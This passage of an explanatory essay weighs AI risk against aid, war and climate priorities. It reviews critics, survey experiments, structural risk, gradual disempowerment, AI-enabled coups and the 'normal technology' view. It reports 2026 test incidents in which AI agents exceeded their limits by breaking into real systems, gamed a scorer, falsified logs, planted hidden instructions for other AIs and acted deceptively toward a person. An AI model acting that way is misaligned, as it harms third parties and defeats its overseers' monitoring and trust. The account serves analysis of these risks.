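Investment in AI is far larger than any of these sums. Bernie Sanders said four companies would spend nearly $700 billion on data centres in 2026, which is four times what the OECD's main donors gave in aid the year before. Rich societies can find this much money when investors expect a return, but the comparison doesn't show that AI spending caused the aid cuts. The companies are investing money from their shareholders and lenders. If they cancelled every data centre, they would return that money or invest it elsewhere rather than give it to aid ministries.

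According to the OECD, donor governments have also attributed the cuts to pressure on public finances, geopolitical tension, defence spending and domestic priorities. Liang and Tian find that many donors justify the cuts by citing military needs, although aid cuts save little compared with the planned increases in military spending. By governments' own account, then, aid is competing for money with another old problem, the threat of war. Putting older problems first would still leave governments to decide which of them should give way when they compete.

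Also, the $700 billion is for building AI, which many people who fear the technology want to slow down. Work on preventing a catastrophe gets far less. The Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million, which equals about 1.5% of one year's fall in aid.

### A concrete route to extinction

A large enough catastrophe would outweigh the present toll, so people who put older problems first also need a reason to discount AI's worst case. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues offered one in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema in July 2023. They asked what would have to happen for a rogue superintelligence to kill everyone.

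They start from past extinctions. When one species has wiped out another, they argue, it has competed for the same resources, hunted its victims or changed the environment they lived in. Greater intelligence wasn't the key. In the Late Devonian period, spreading plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. Richards and colleagues then argue that none of these routes is open to AI as it stands:

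- **Competition for resources.** People supply AI with its electricity, chips and networks. An AI system could do without people only if machines ran everything from mines to chip factories, and robots are improving more slowly than software.
- **Hunting.** An AI system could kill huge numbers of people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build such weapons and give it control of them.
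- **Changing the environment.** People decide how many data centres to build and how to power them.

Each of these steps would take time and be visible, giving people what the essay calls "checkpoints" for intervening. Until the world gets closer to one of them, Richards and colleagues think extinction by AI should rank below climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They still support some research on the risk of extinction by AI.

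In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply that checkpoints offer little protection if they come after a superintelligence exists. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion could make money on financial markets, or talk people into giving it what it lacks. Richards and colleagues anticipated the point about manipulation, and propose fighting today's scams and teaching people to recognise false information. These measures would help against a skilled human fraudster but might not be enough against a superintelligence.

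Misuse is a larger gap in the argument. The billion deaths Bill Gates fears would require a small group with a pathogen, not automated mines or a rogue machine. Richards and colleagues accept that misuse of AI could cause "massive death". Their essay is therefore an argument against ranking extinction by rogue AI first, and much of the case for ranking AI first remains.

They also compare the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. If a loss is infinite, any chance of it above zero outranks every other problem, so this reasoning would justify almost anything. The criticism is fair to anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, but it doesn't apply to a calculation with finite numbers, such as one that multiplies a stated probability of extinction by 8 billion deaths.

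Their comparison with asteroids has a different weakness. They point out that the world spends little on deflecting asteroids, even though one could end humanity. But astronomers know how rarely large asteroids strike, while nobody has a record of past cases from which to estimate the danger from AI.

Oren Etzioni's choice between an escaped AI and an escaped virus also depends on how easily one can imagine the way each would cause harm. People know how a virus kills millions, and it needs no factories or power stations to spread. After describing the fear that future AI systems will resist being shut down, Broad and Metz quote him as saying "We are very far away." But the two worries overlap, because their article also reports that Anthropic said the same week that it had stopped several scientists from using its AI in research that could lead to biological weapons.

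Broad and Metz also quote sceptics who distrust where the fear of AI comes from. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, says many people in the field interpret every event through a story they have told for more than a decade. That may be true, but a belief can predate the evidence for it and still be correct. Toby Ord has changed several of the risk estimates he made in 2020. He now thinks the risk from climate change has fallen and the risk from nuclear war has risen, and he sees no clear direction for the risk from AI. Even someone who cares mainly about existential risk could therefore find new reasons to work on an older problem.

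### Importance and urgency

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan replied to the Statement on AI Risk on the day it came out, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argue that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should have shut down their data centres. If they thought the danger depended on a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, it was less urgent than the continuing pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change.

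This was a good challenge to the executives, but it confuses when the harm arrives with when people must act to prevent it. Urgency depends on when they must act, which can be long before the harm. A town that needs ten years to build a flood wall has to start ten years before the flood. Geoffrey Hinton's "maybe a year" was a deadline for acting.

Lazar and colleagues also write that the future of AI is "fundamentally within our collective control", perhaps more so than pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. They mean that people should ask whether they want such systems at all. But the test of tractability favours working on dangers that people can control, so this part of their essay supports working on AI.

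### Whether talk of extinction distracts

Some critics think that talk of extinction from AI is both mistaken and harmful, because it draws attention away from better-established problems. One complaint is that it distracts from AI's present harms, as the journal Nature argued in a 2023 editorial. The other is that it distracts from problems unrelated to AI. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper about how people discuss risk in public, quotes a Washington Post article in which critics say that people who fear AI obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others".

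Richards and colleagues make both complaints. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, funders have limited money, and people copy one another in choosing what to worry about. They add that work on AI's known harms also helps prevent an eventual catastrophe, while a focus on catastrophe may hinder work on those harms. All of this is plausible, but they don't measure how much attention moves from one concern to another.

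Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument about AI's present harms step by step. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate public debate about AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets AI companies frame the debate around future risks.
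- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI rather than present AI.

The second premise is that if these effects occur, talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues test them by asking whether each supposed effect is happening, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

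Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the distraction argument. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. Swoboda and colleagues still accept that some distraction is possible, because different risks can call for different measures. Cleaning biased data, for example, may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

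Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so he isn't neutral. Anyone can check the examples, but they come mostly from the United States and end in 2024. A few laws can show that politicians still dealt with present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### The survey experiments

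Experiments can answer that kind of question, at least for public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third 4,800 in the United States.

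Three groups of participants read five news headlines, each with a few opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was to happen within ten years, or how large the impact would be.

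The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, concern about immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed ratings of those harms, compared with the control group.

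| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

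A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change that large. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they tested 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests some will fall below 0.05 by chance.

Six of the seven changes are increases. The exception is a fall in the rated impact of immediate harms in the second study. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. The title's claim that extinction narratives "do not distract" is slightly too strong. It is more accurate to say that Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of distraction across three studies. In the third study, participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

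Five headlines are very limited exposure, however. Critics who complain of distraction are concerned with how years of coverage affect legislators and funders, which a short online survey can't reproduce. Hoes and Gilardi also ran all three studies between February and June 2024, when AI catastrophe was a less prominent political issue than it is now.

### Attention to poverty, climate and war

All this evidence concerns AI's present harms. Much less is known about whether AI draws attention away from malaria, climate change or war. Hoes and Gilardi came closest in this debate to testing that when they asked about the importance of other societal issues, but their article does not report the result.

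Other evidence is indirect. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argued in November 2025 that campaigns built on existential risk have failed to mobilise the public for long. If so, those campaigns can't have taken much public attention from other problems. But by September 2026, AI took up nearly half of António Guterres's remarks at one briefing, though he still put the Middle East first.

Rankings are poor evidence that AI is distracting people from older problems, because one item can rise only if another falls. When AXA's experts moved AI above climate change in 2026, climate change would have fallen in the ranking even if every expert was as worried about it as before.

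Budgets would be better evidence that AI is distracting from older problems, but timing alone can mislead. Aid peaked in 2023, the year of the Statement on AI Risk, and has fallen since. The reasons the OECD lists for the cuts do not support a link between the two, and US aid fell because of decisions about aid itself. Evidence of distraction would be a ministry or foundation that moved money from poverty, climate or war to preventing AI catastrophe.

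The clearest examples of AI drawing effort away from older problems are probably individual careers, such as that of a young doctor who takes 80,000 Hours' advice and leaves global health for AI policy. But few people work on the most serious risks from AI, and many of them would never have worked on malaria.

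## The case that AI risk is a human problem

Most people who see AI risk as a human problem accept that AI could do great harm, but they blame people rather than machines. They point to companies that chase profit, states that fear falling behind one another, a few people who hold too much power, and institutions too weak to restrain them. In their view, governments should deal with these faults first, because they also contribute to war and poverty, and a society that corrected them would have much less to fear from AI.

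The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave this view its best-known form in a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. He said that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", according to the transcript quoted in the blog post *Ted Chiang*. He explained that people fear how capitalism will use technology against them. In a 2017 essay that Boucher quotes, Chiang argued that when Silicon Valley's capitalists imagine a superintelligent AI ending the world, they are picturing unchecked capitalism, and so have created "a devil in their own image". In a later essay, he compares AI to the management consultancy McKinsey. *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (Schneier, 2023) quotes his central worry in that essay, that companies will buy AI to cut costs and it will serve as "capital's willing executioners".

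Scholars in other fields reach a similar view. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that the promise and the dread of superintelligence are both hype, which helps companies sell automation that worsens jobs and public services. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology doesn't spread prosperity by itself. In early industrial England, factory owners grew rich for decades while most workers gained little, and that changed only after workers organised and won a political voice. The people who control a technology choose what it is for, so Acemoglu and Johnson want more people to have a say in that choice.

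Chiang's explanation of why executives fear superintelligence can't show whether such a system would be dangerous. He addresses that separately in a New Yorker article, described in Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, where he says that an intelligence explosion looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. Someone who rejects that argument can accept everything he says about companies and still fear superintelligence.

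Capitalism is also too narrow an explanation. The Soviet Union was not capitalist, yet it built an enormous nuclear arsenal and the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl. A convincing account of the human causes has to include rivalry between states and carelessness inside institutions, whoever owns them.

### Accident, misuse and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) sorts the causes more precisely. Analysts at the time usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended. The paper adds a third category, structural risk, which comes from the pressures on everyone involved.

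Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate misuse, accident and structural risks by asking whose behaviour would have to change. To prevent misuse, a government can try to change a malicious person's motives or keep the technology out of that person's reach. To prevent an accident, a company can make its engineers more careful or more capable. A risk is structural if changing any one person's behaviour would leave it about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

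One of their examples is the outbreak of the First World War. Some historians argue that European railways helped cause it, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI could put similar pressure on nuclear states. If it helped one country track another's missiles and submarines, the second country might fear losing its ability to retaliate and might escalate first in a crisis, which could lead to war even if neither side used AI weapons.

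An apparent accident can also have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake, fearing that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

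The Uber case doesn't fit the definition of structural risk neatly, because one engineer who insisted on leaving the automatic braking on might have saved the victim's life. The structural claim is that even then, under the same pressure, Uber's self-driving unit would probably have taken some other dangerous shortcut.

Labels are a weak guide in such cases. A company that releases a system it knows it hasn't tested properly intends no harm, but "accident" seems too kind a word for the result. It is more useful to ask whether a danger would remain if nobody meant harm, or if people cooperated. A terrorist group that uses AI to make a virus is a danger only because somebody means harm. A race in which companies skip safety tests can happen without ill will, but it would end if the companies could agree to stop and trust one another to keep the agreement. If an AI system does serious harm that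 nobody asked for, and neither malice nor rivalry is involved, the machine itself is part of the problem.

### The incidents of 2026

Three sets of incidents in 2026 bear directly on whether AI risk is a human problem. All occurred during cybersecurity tests, in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) try to break into practice targets. To measure what the models could do, the testers ran them without some or all of the safeguards that protect ordinary customers.

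The most serious incident was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

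OpenAI's staff made several mistakes. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company had software for monitoring its models' written reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

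OpenAI had also given the agents work that they may have been unable to finish honestly. Before the attack, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. In earlier training, agents had sometimes received rewards after cheating, which may have taught them to cheat again.

Nobody had asked the agents to contact one another, leave the test environment or attack another company. METR found that they joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. One agent stopped for that reason, then resumed when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to block the transfer of private data. Agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records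 it checked. This effort gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer didn't run the check they were trying to defeat.

Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That makes the attack less sinister but harder to reconcile with the view that AI risk is a human problem, because hundreds of agents did serious damage that no one involved wanted. OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

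The evidence about the agents is better than that about the staff. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and saw over a thousand unredacted records, though OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry and could remove non-public details from the report. The investigators had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the reading. The inquiry did not cover how OpenAI handled the warnings, so the account of the human errors comes largely from OpenAI itself. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent inquiries into whether particular training runs produced the misbehaviour.

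Human error explains more of what went wrong at Anthropic. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the break-ins to a misunderstanding with an outside company that ran the tests. The instructions told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access. A model that relied on its instructions had reason to treat everything it found as part of the exercise.

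The three models behaved differently once they saw signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked one company in four separate runs. It eventually recognised in all four that the company was real, and carried on each time.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems then ran. It had noted that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but it persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the date was 2026.
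- An internal test model broke into a company's application, concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

Anthropic judges the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". That judgement is fair for the test model and partly fair for Mythos 5, though Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have. It is much less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 kept going because it assumed real systems were part of the challenge, but describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

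The third case came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Late in July it ran a cybersecurity test 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took unapproved actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes.

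The human contribution to the incident was AISI's deliberate decision to give its agents internet access, so the agents didn't break out of anything. According to Scientific American, the agents' own actions included sending malicious files to real people and planting hidden instructions meant to manipulate other AI systems. AISI called one sequence its clearest example yet of an agent using sustained, possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The person, who maintained a software project, rejected the agent's code. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI wants readers to treat the incident "with caution and nuance", and that neither model is on sale in the form AISI tested.

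The security writer Bruce Schneier calls such acts "genie behavior" (Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*). The name fits because a genie grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. More careful instructions would help, and in all three cases better preparation would probably have prevented most of the trouble. But that doesn't mean greed or rivalry caused it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't blame commercial pressure for their mistakes, though companies have little reason to volunteer that. AISI is a public body with nothing to sell, and its test still went wrong, although the models came from companies. The incidents are good evidence that human carelessness is a cause, but so far they provide little evidence about the role of capitalism. The models also did harmful things that their instructions didn't call for, and carelessness would matter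 far less if models didn't do this.

### Gradual disempowerment

In the 2026 incidents, agents went beyond what people wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

The argument begins with two reasons that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well today. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, the dependence ends, and so does much of the reason to keep people healthy, educated and content.

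Competition would drive the change. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to one that lets AI decide faster, and states face the same pressure from rivals. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century. Suppose an economy produces $100 and workers receive $60. If AI makes the economy ten times larger but workers' share falls to 10%, they receive $100. They are richer but have a smaller share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. If their share falls to 3%, they receive $30, half of what they had before. If AI companies also bid up the price of land and energy, people might struggle to afford basic necessities, which is absolute disempowerment.

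Governments could respond by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would create a new problem. People would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. They point to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments can often ignore their citizens. Norway remains a democracy despite its large oil revenues, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. It also still needs its citizens' work, which a state run by AI might not.

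In this account, nobody has to intend harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as caused by many AI systems rather than one. Cooperation would remove much of the danger, since firms and states that trusted one another could agree to keep people in charge, but some would remain. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to turn to AI for affection and patience because other people rarely have enough to give, and people could make that choice without any pressure from competitors.

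The argument depends on AI eventually replacing people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. If AI stalls while firms and governments still need many human workers, those workers keep their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome. They suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening human control over institutions, and studying how to keep whole societies, not only individual AI systems, in line with what people want.

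### AI-enabled coups

A few people could also take power deliberately. 80,000 Hours argues that a group with a vast AI workforce wouldn't need willing soldiers and officials. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, makes this argument more fully and describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. A head of state or of a company could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into AI systems during training, and it could spread to later systems, including military ones, without anyone noticing. A handful of people could have sole use of the most capable systems, which would put them far ahead of everyone else in planning, hacking and weapons design.

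The danger that someone will use AI to seize power is plainly a human problem, because it would largely disappear if nobody wanted to do so. But its remedies are partly technical. Most developers are trying to build AI that reliably does what its operator wants, which is also what somebody planning a coup needs. To prevent a coup, models would have to refuse certain orders even from their rightful owners, and outside auditors would need ways to detect hidden loyalties. A coup could also end in loss of control, which makes it a large risk for the person attempting it. After they had pushed aside everyone who could stop them, there might be nobody left to help if the AI stopped obeying.

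Protecting against coups can also conflict with protecting against misuse. Davidson and colleagues want several parties to share access to the most capable systems so that no small group has an overwhelming lead. But sharing access too widely would give the same abilities to people who want to make biological weapons.

### Where to intervene

The root cause of a problem isn't always the best place to act on it. Poverty is a root cause of malaria deaths, but a bed net protects a child whose family is still poor. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT customers get. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if they had been told clearly which systems were out of bounds. Both claims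 come from the companies themselves, but neither remedy requires anyone to become less greedy.

Such remedies work only if people use them. OpenAI already had the monitoring that would have raised the alarm, and Uber's car already had an emergency brake. OpenAI has since paused some training and required monitoring for its most capable models, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that lasting safety also depends on changing the pressures people work under. Legislatures and courts can change those pressures within a country by passing rules and making companies liable for harm, although regulators often lack money and expertise. No higher authority can impose rules on countries, and rivalry between the United States and China makes agreement harder.

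A danger can be serious even if people cause it. People built every nuclear weapon, and only people can decide to launch one, yet few would call nuclear war a minor threat. A human cause is also not a reason for governments to reform capitalism or end international rivalry before they work on AI itself. People have worked on those projects for generations, while companies are releasing more capable models every few months. Some reforms, such as competent regulators and clear liability, would also help with older problems, so a government can start on them before settling what causes AI risk.

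The case for starting with institutions is strongest for coups and gradual disempowerment. Even a perfectly obedient model would not stop an owner who wanted to rule alone, and it would still take over work that gives ordinary people their bargaining power. Better-behaved models would, however, have prevented much of the trouble in 2026.

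## The case that AI can be governed like other technologies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also think the danger from AI depends mostly on people and institutions, but they have more faith in the institutions. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that societies can manage AI much as they managed electricity and the internet, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs.

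Narayanan calls AI a "normal" technology, but he expects it to bring changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, spread over decades. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* argues that "normal" is the wrong word if he expects machines to eventually take over much of human work. The objection to the title is fair, but his argument doesn't depend on the word.

### From invention to everyday use

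Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention (new methods, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT), innovation (products that use those methods) and diffusion (the spread of those products through workplaces and homes). Invention can be very fast while diffusion stays slow, and they think most of AI's good and harm comes only once people use it.

Narayanan described a further stage, adaptation, in which organisations rebuild their work around the technology, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July 2026. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and gained little. The large gains took about 40 years, because owners first had to lay out their factories around the production line and change how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan thinks adaptation to AI will also take decades and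 has barely begun, even among programmers.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave or what will happen to them, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

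Adoption figures also depend heavily on what they count. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, adds that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after those models came out. However, their use rose dramatically once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, which shows that barriers to adoption can sometimes be removed quickly.

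### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A system that plans brilliantly has little power without money, passwords or permission to act. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, so they want to stop capable systems from gaining power. People who fear superintelligence often assume that a sufficiently capable system will become powerful. Most of them doubt that anyone can prevent this, and try instead to make sure that powerful systems will have good aims.

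The two authors also doubt that AI will far outperform people who use AI. Office workers today can do things that would have astonished anyone in the ancient world because of learning and tools rather than biology. They predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more for safety, because a system that could persuade its operators to do anything could get around most controls.

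Those controls are mostly ordinary engineering. A company can give an agent only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, stop it automatically when it crosses a limit, and make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every step, because that person would soon approve everything without looking. They expect market pressure to help, since badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and pulled ahead, while Cruise took more risks and lost its licence. But that evidence comes from only four companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a counterexample. Its harms are hard to trace to a product, and neither customers nor regulators forced companies to be careful.

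In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test at OpenAI. OpenAI estimates that monitoring software it wasn't running would have raised the alarm in time. That supports the claim that ordinary controls can work, though it also shows that a leading company may not use them. The attack is harder to reconcile with the claim that risks come mainly from putting AI to use, because it happened before any customer was involved.

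### Resilience and restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor favour a policy of *resilience*, which means building many defences across society so that accidents and attacks do less damage. They contrast it with *nonproliferation*, which means restricting who can have powerful AI. Nonproliferation measures include licences for building models, export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

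They object to restriction mainly because they think it would fail. Making a nuclear bomb takes enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but many organisations already know how to build capable AI models, and the cost keeps falling. Restriction would also leave more of the world relying on a few companies' models, so one flaw could expose all their users at once.

Many resilience measures would help whether or not superintelligence is coming. Governments could protect whistleblowers, build early warning systems, hire more technical experts and require companies to report incidents. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called resilience the most neglected defence and said it "must become central". They were announcing a nonprofit that will study how institutions can adapt.

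Some resilience measures would do harm if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong. Releasing open models spreads AI's benefits and gives defenders better tools, but they admit that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They want governments to pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course. That approach is reasonable for most policies but gives little protection with open models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

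### How each would handle a cyberattack

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is a normal technology. He accepted that its effects on jobs would be slow, but thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, using cyberattacks as a main example.

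Suppose a company trains a model that finds flaws in software far faster than any earlier model. Criminals could use it to break into hospitals' computer systems, and the hospitals' software suppliers could use it to find and fix the same flaws.

A government that relied on resilience would pay experts to test hospitals, schools and power grids with the new model. It would also reward people who report flaws and help small organisations install the fixes. The world dealt with earlier threats in roughly this way. Internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and the response was safer browsers and faster repairs rather than limits on who could own a computer. Programs that find flaws at a scale no human could match have been free to download for years, and they have helped defenders a great deal, because defenders can inspect their own systems from the inside. Kapoor and Narayanan admit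 that the change was painful and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

A government that relied on restriction would license the model, ban open-weight versions and let only approved organisations use it. The company could also train the model to refuse criminals, but this has limited use because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Restriction would slow criminals down until a similar model became widely available, which Kapoor and Narayanan estimate would take a few months at most.

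How much those months are worth depends on what defenders do with them. As a rough guide,

share of flaws fixed before criminals get the model = share fixed per month × months of delay

Suppose, using invented figures, that defenders fix 5% of the flaws each month and restriction delays criminals by four months. Defenders then fix 20% of the flaws in time, or 80% if the government also helps them work four times as fast. Without any delay, they fix none in time, however fast they work. Restriction and help for defenders therefore work better together than the debate between them suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, since they say that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

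Resilience depends on defenders gaining at least as much from the new model as attackers do. If defenders gain less, perhaps because small hospitals can't install fixes quickly enough, criminals will have the advantage until the fixes are in place. If the model is open, they will also keep access to it.

Restricting access to an AI model works only if it keeps the model away from criminals. If it doesn't, criminals can use the model while many defenders are still waiting for permission. The government may then impose tighter controls, such as limits on what researchers can publish. The United States once restricted encryption software for fear that it would help criminals, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

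A mistaken restriction can do great harm, but a government can lift it, whereas a mistaken release is permanent. This is a reason to delay the release of the most dangerous models for a short time, which defenders would need to use well, but it doesn't justify keeping those models from the public indefinitely.

### Fast adoption in some fields

One objection is that AI is already spreading quickly where it works well. Programmers have rapidly adopted coding agents, and Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code.

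Narayanan replies that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, checking it and making it work for customers. If coding took no time, a project would still take two-thirds as long, so engineers could finish at most one and a half times as many projects. He also recalls that Geoffrey Hinton predicted about a decade ago that radiologists would be nearly extinct within five years. Radiologists have taken up AI enthusiastically, and their number has grown.

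Unreliability also holds adoption back. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time because it completes the same 70% of tasks every time, a company can safely give it those tasks. If it instead fails unpredictably on any task three times in ten, it is nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose steeply in that time, but reliability, which includes this kind of consistency, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

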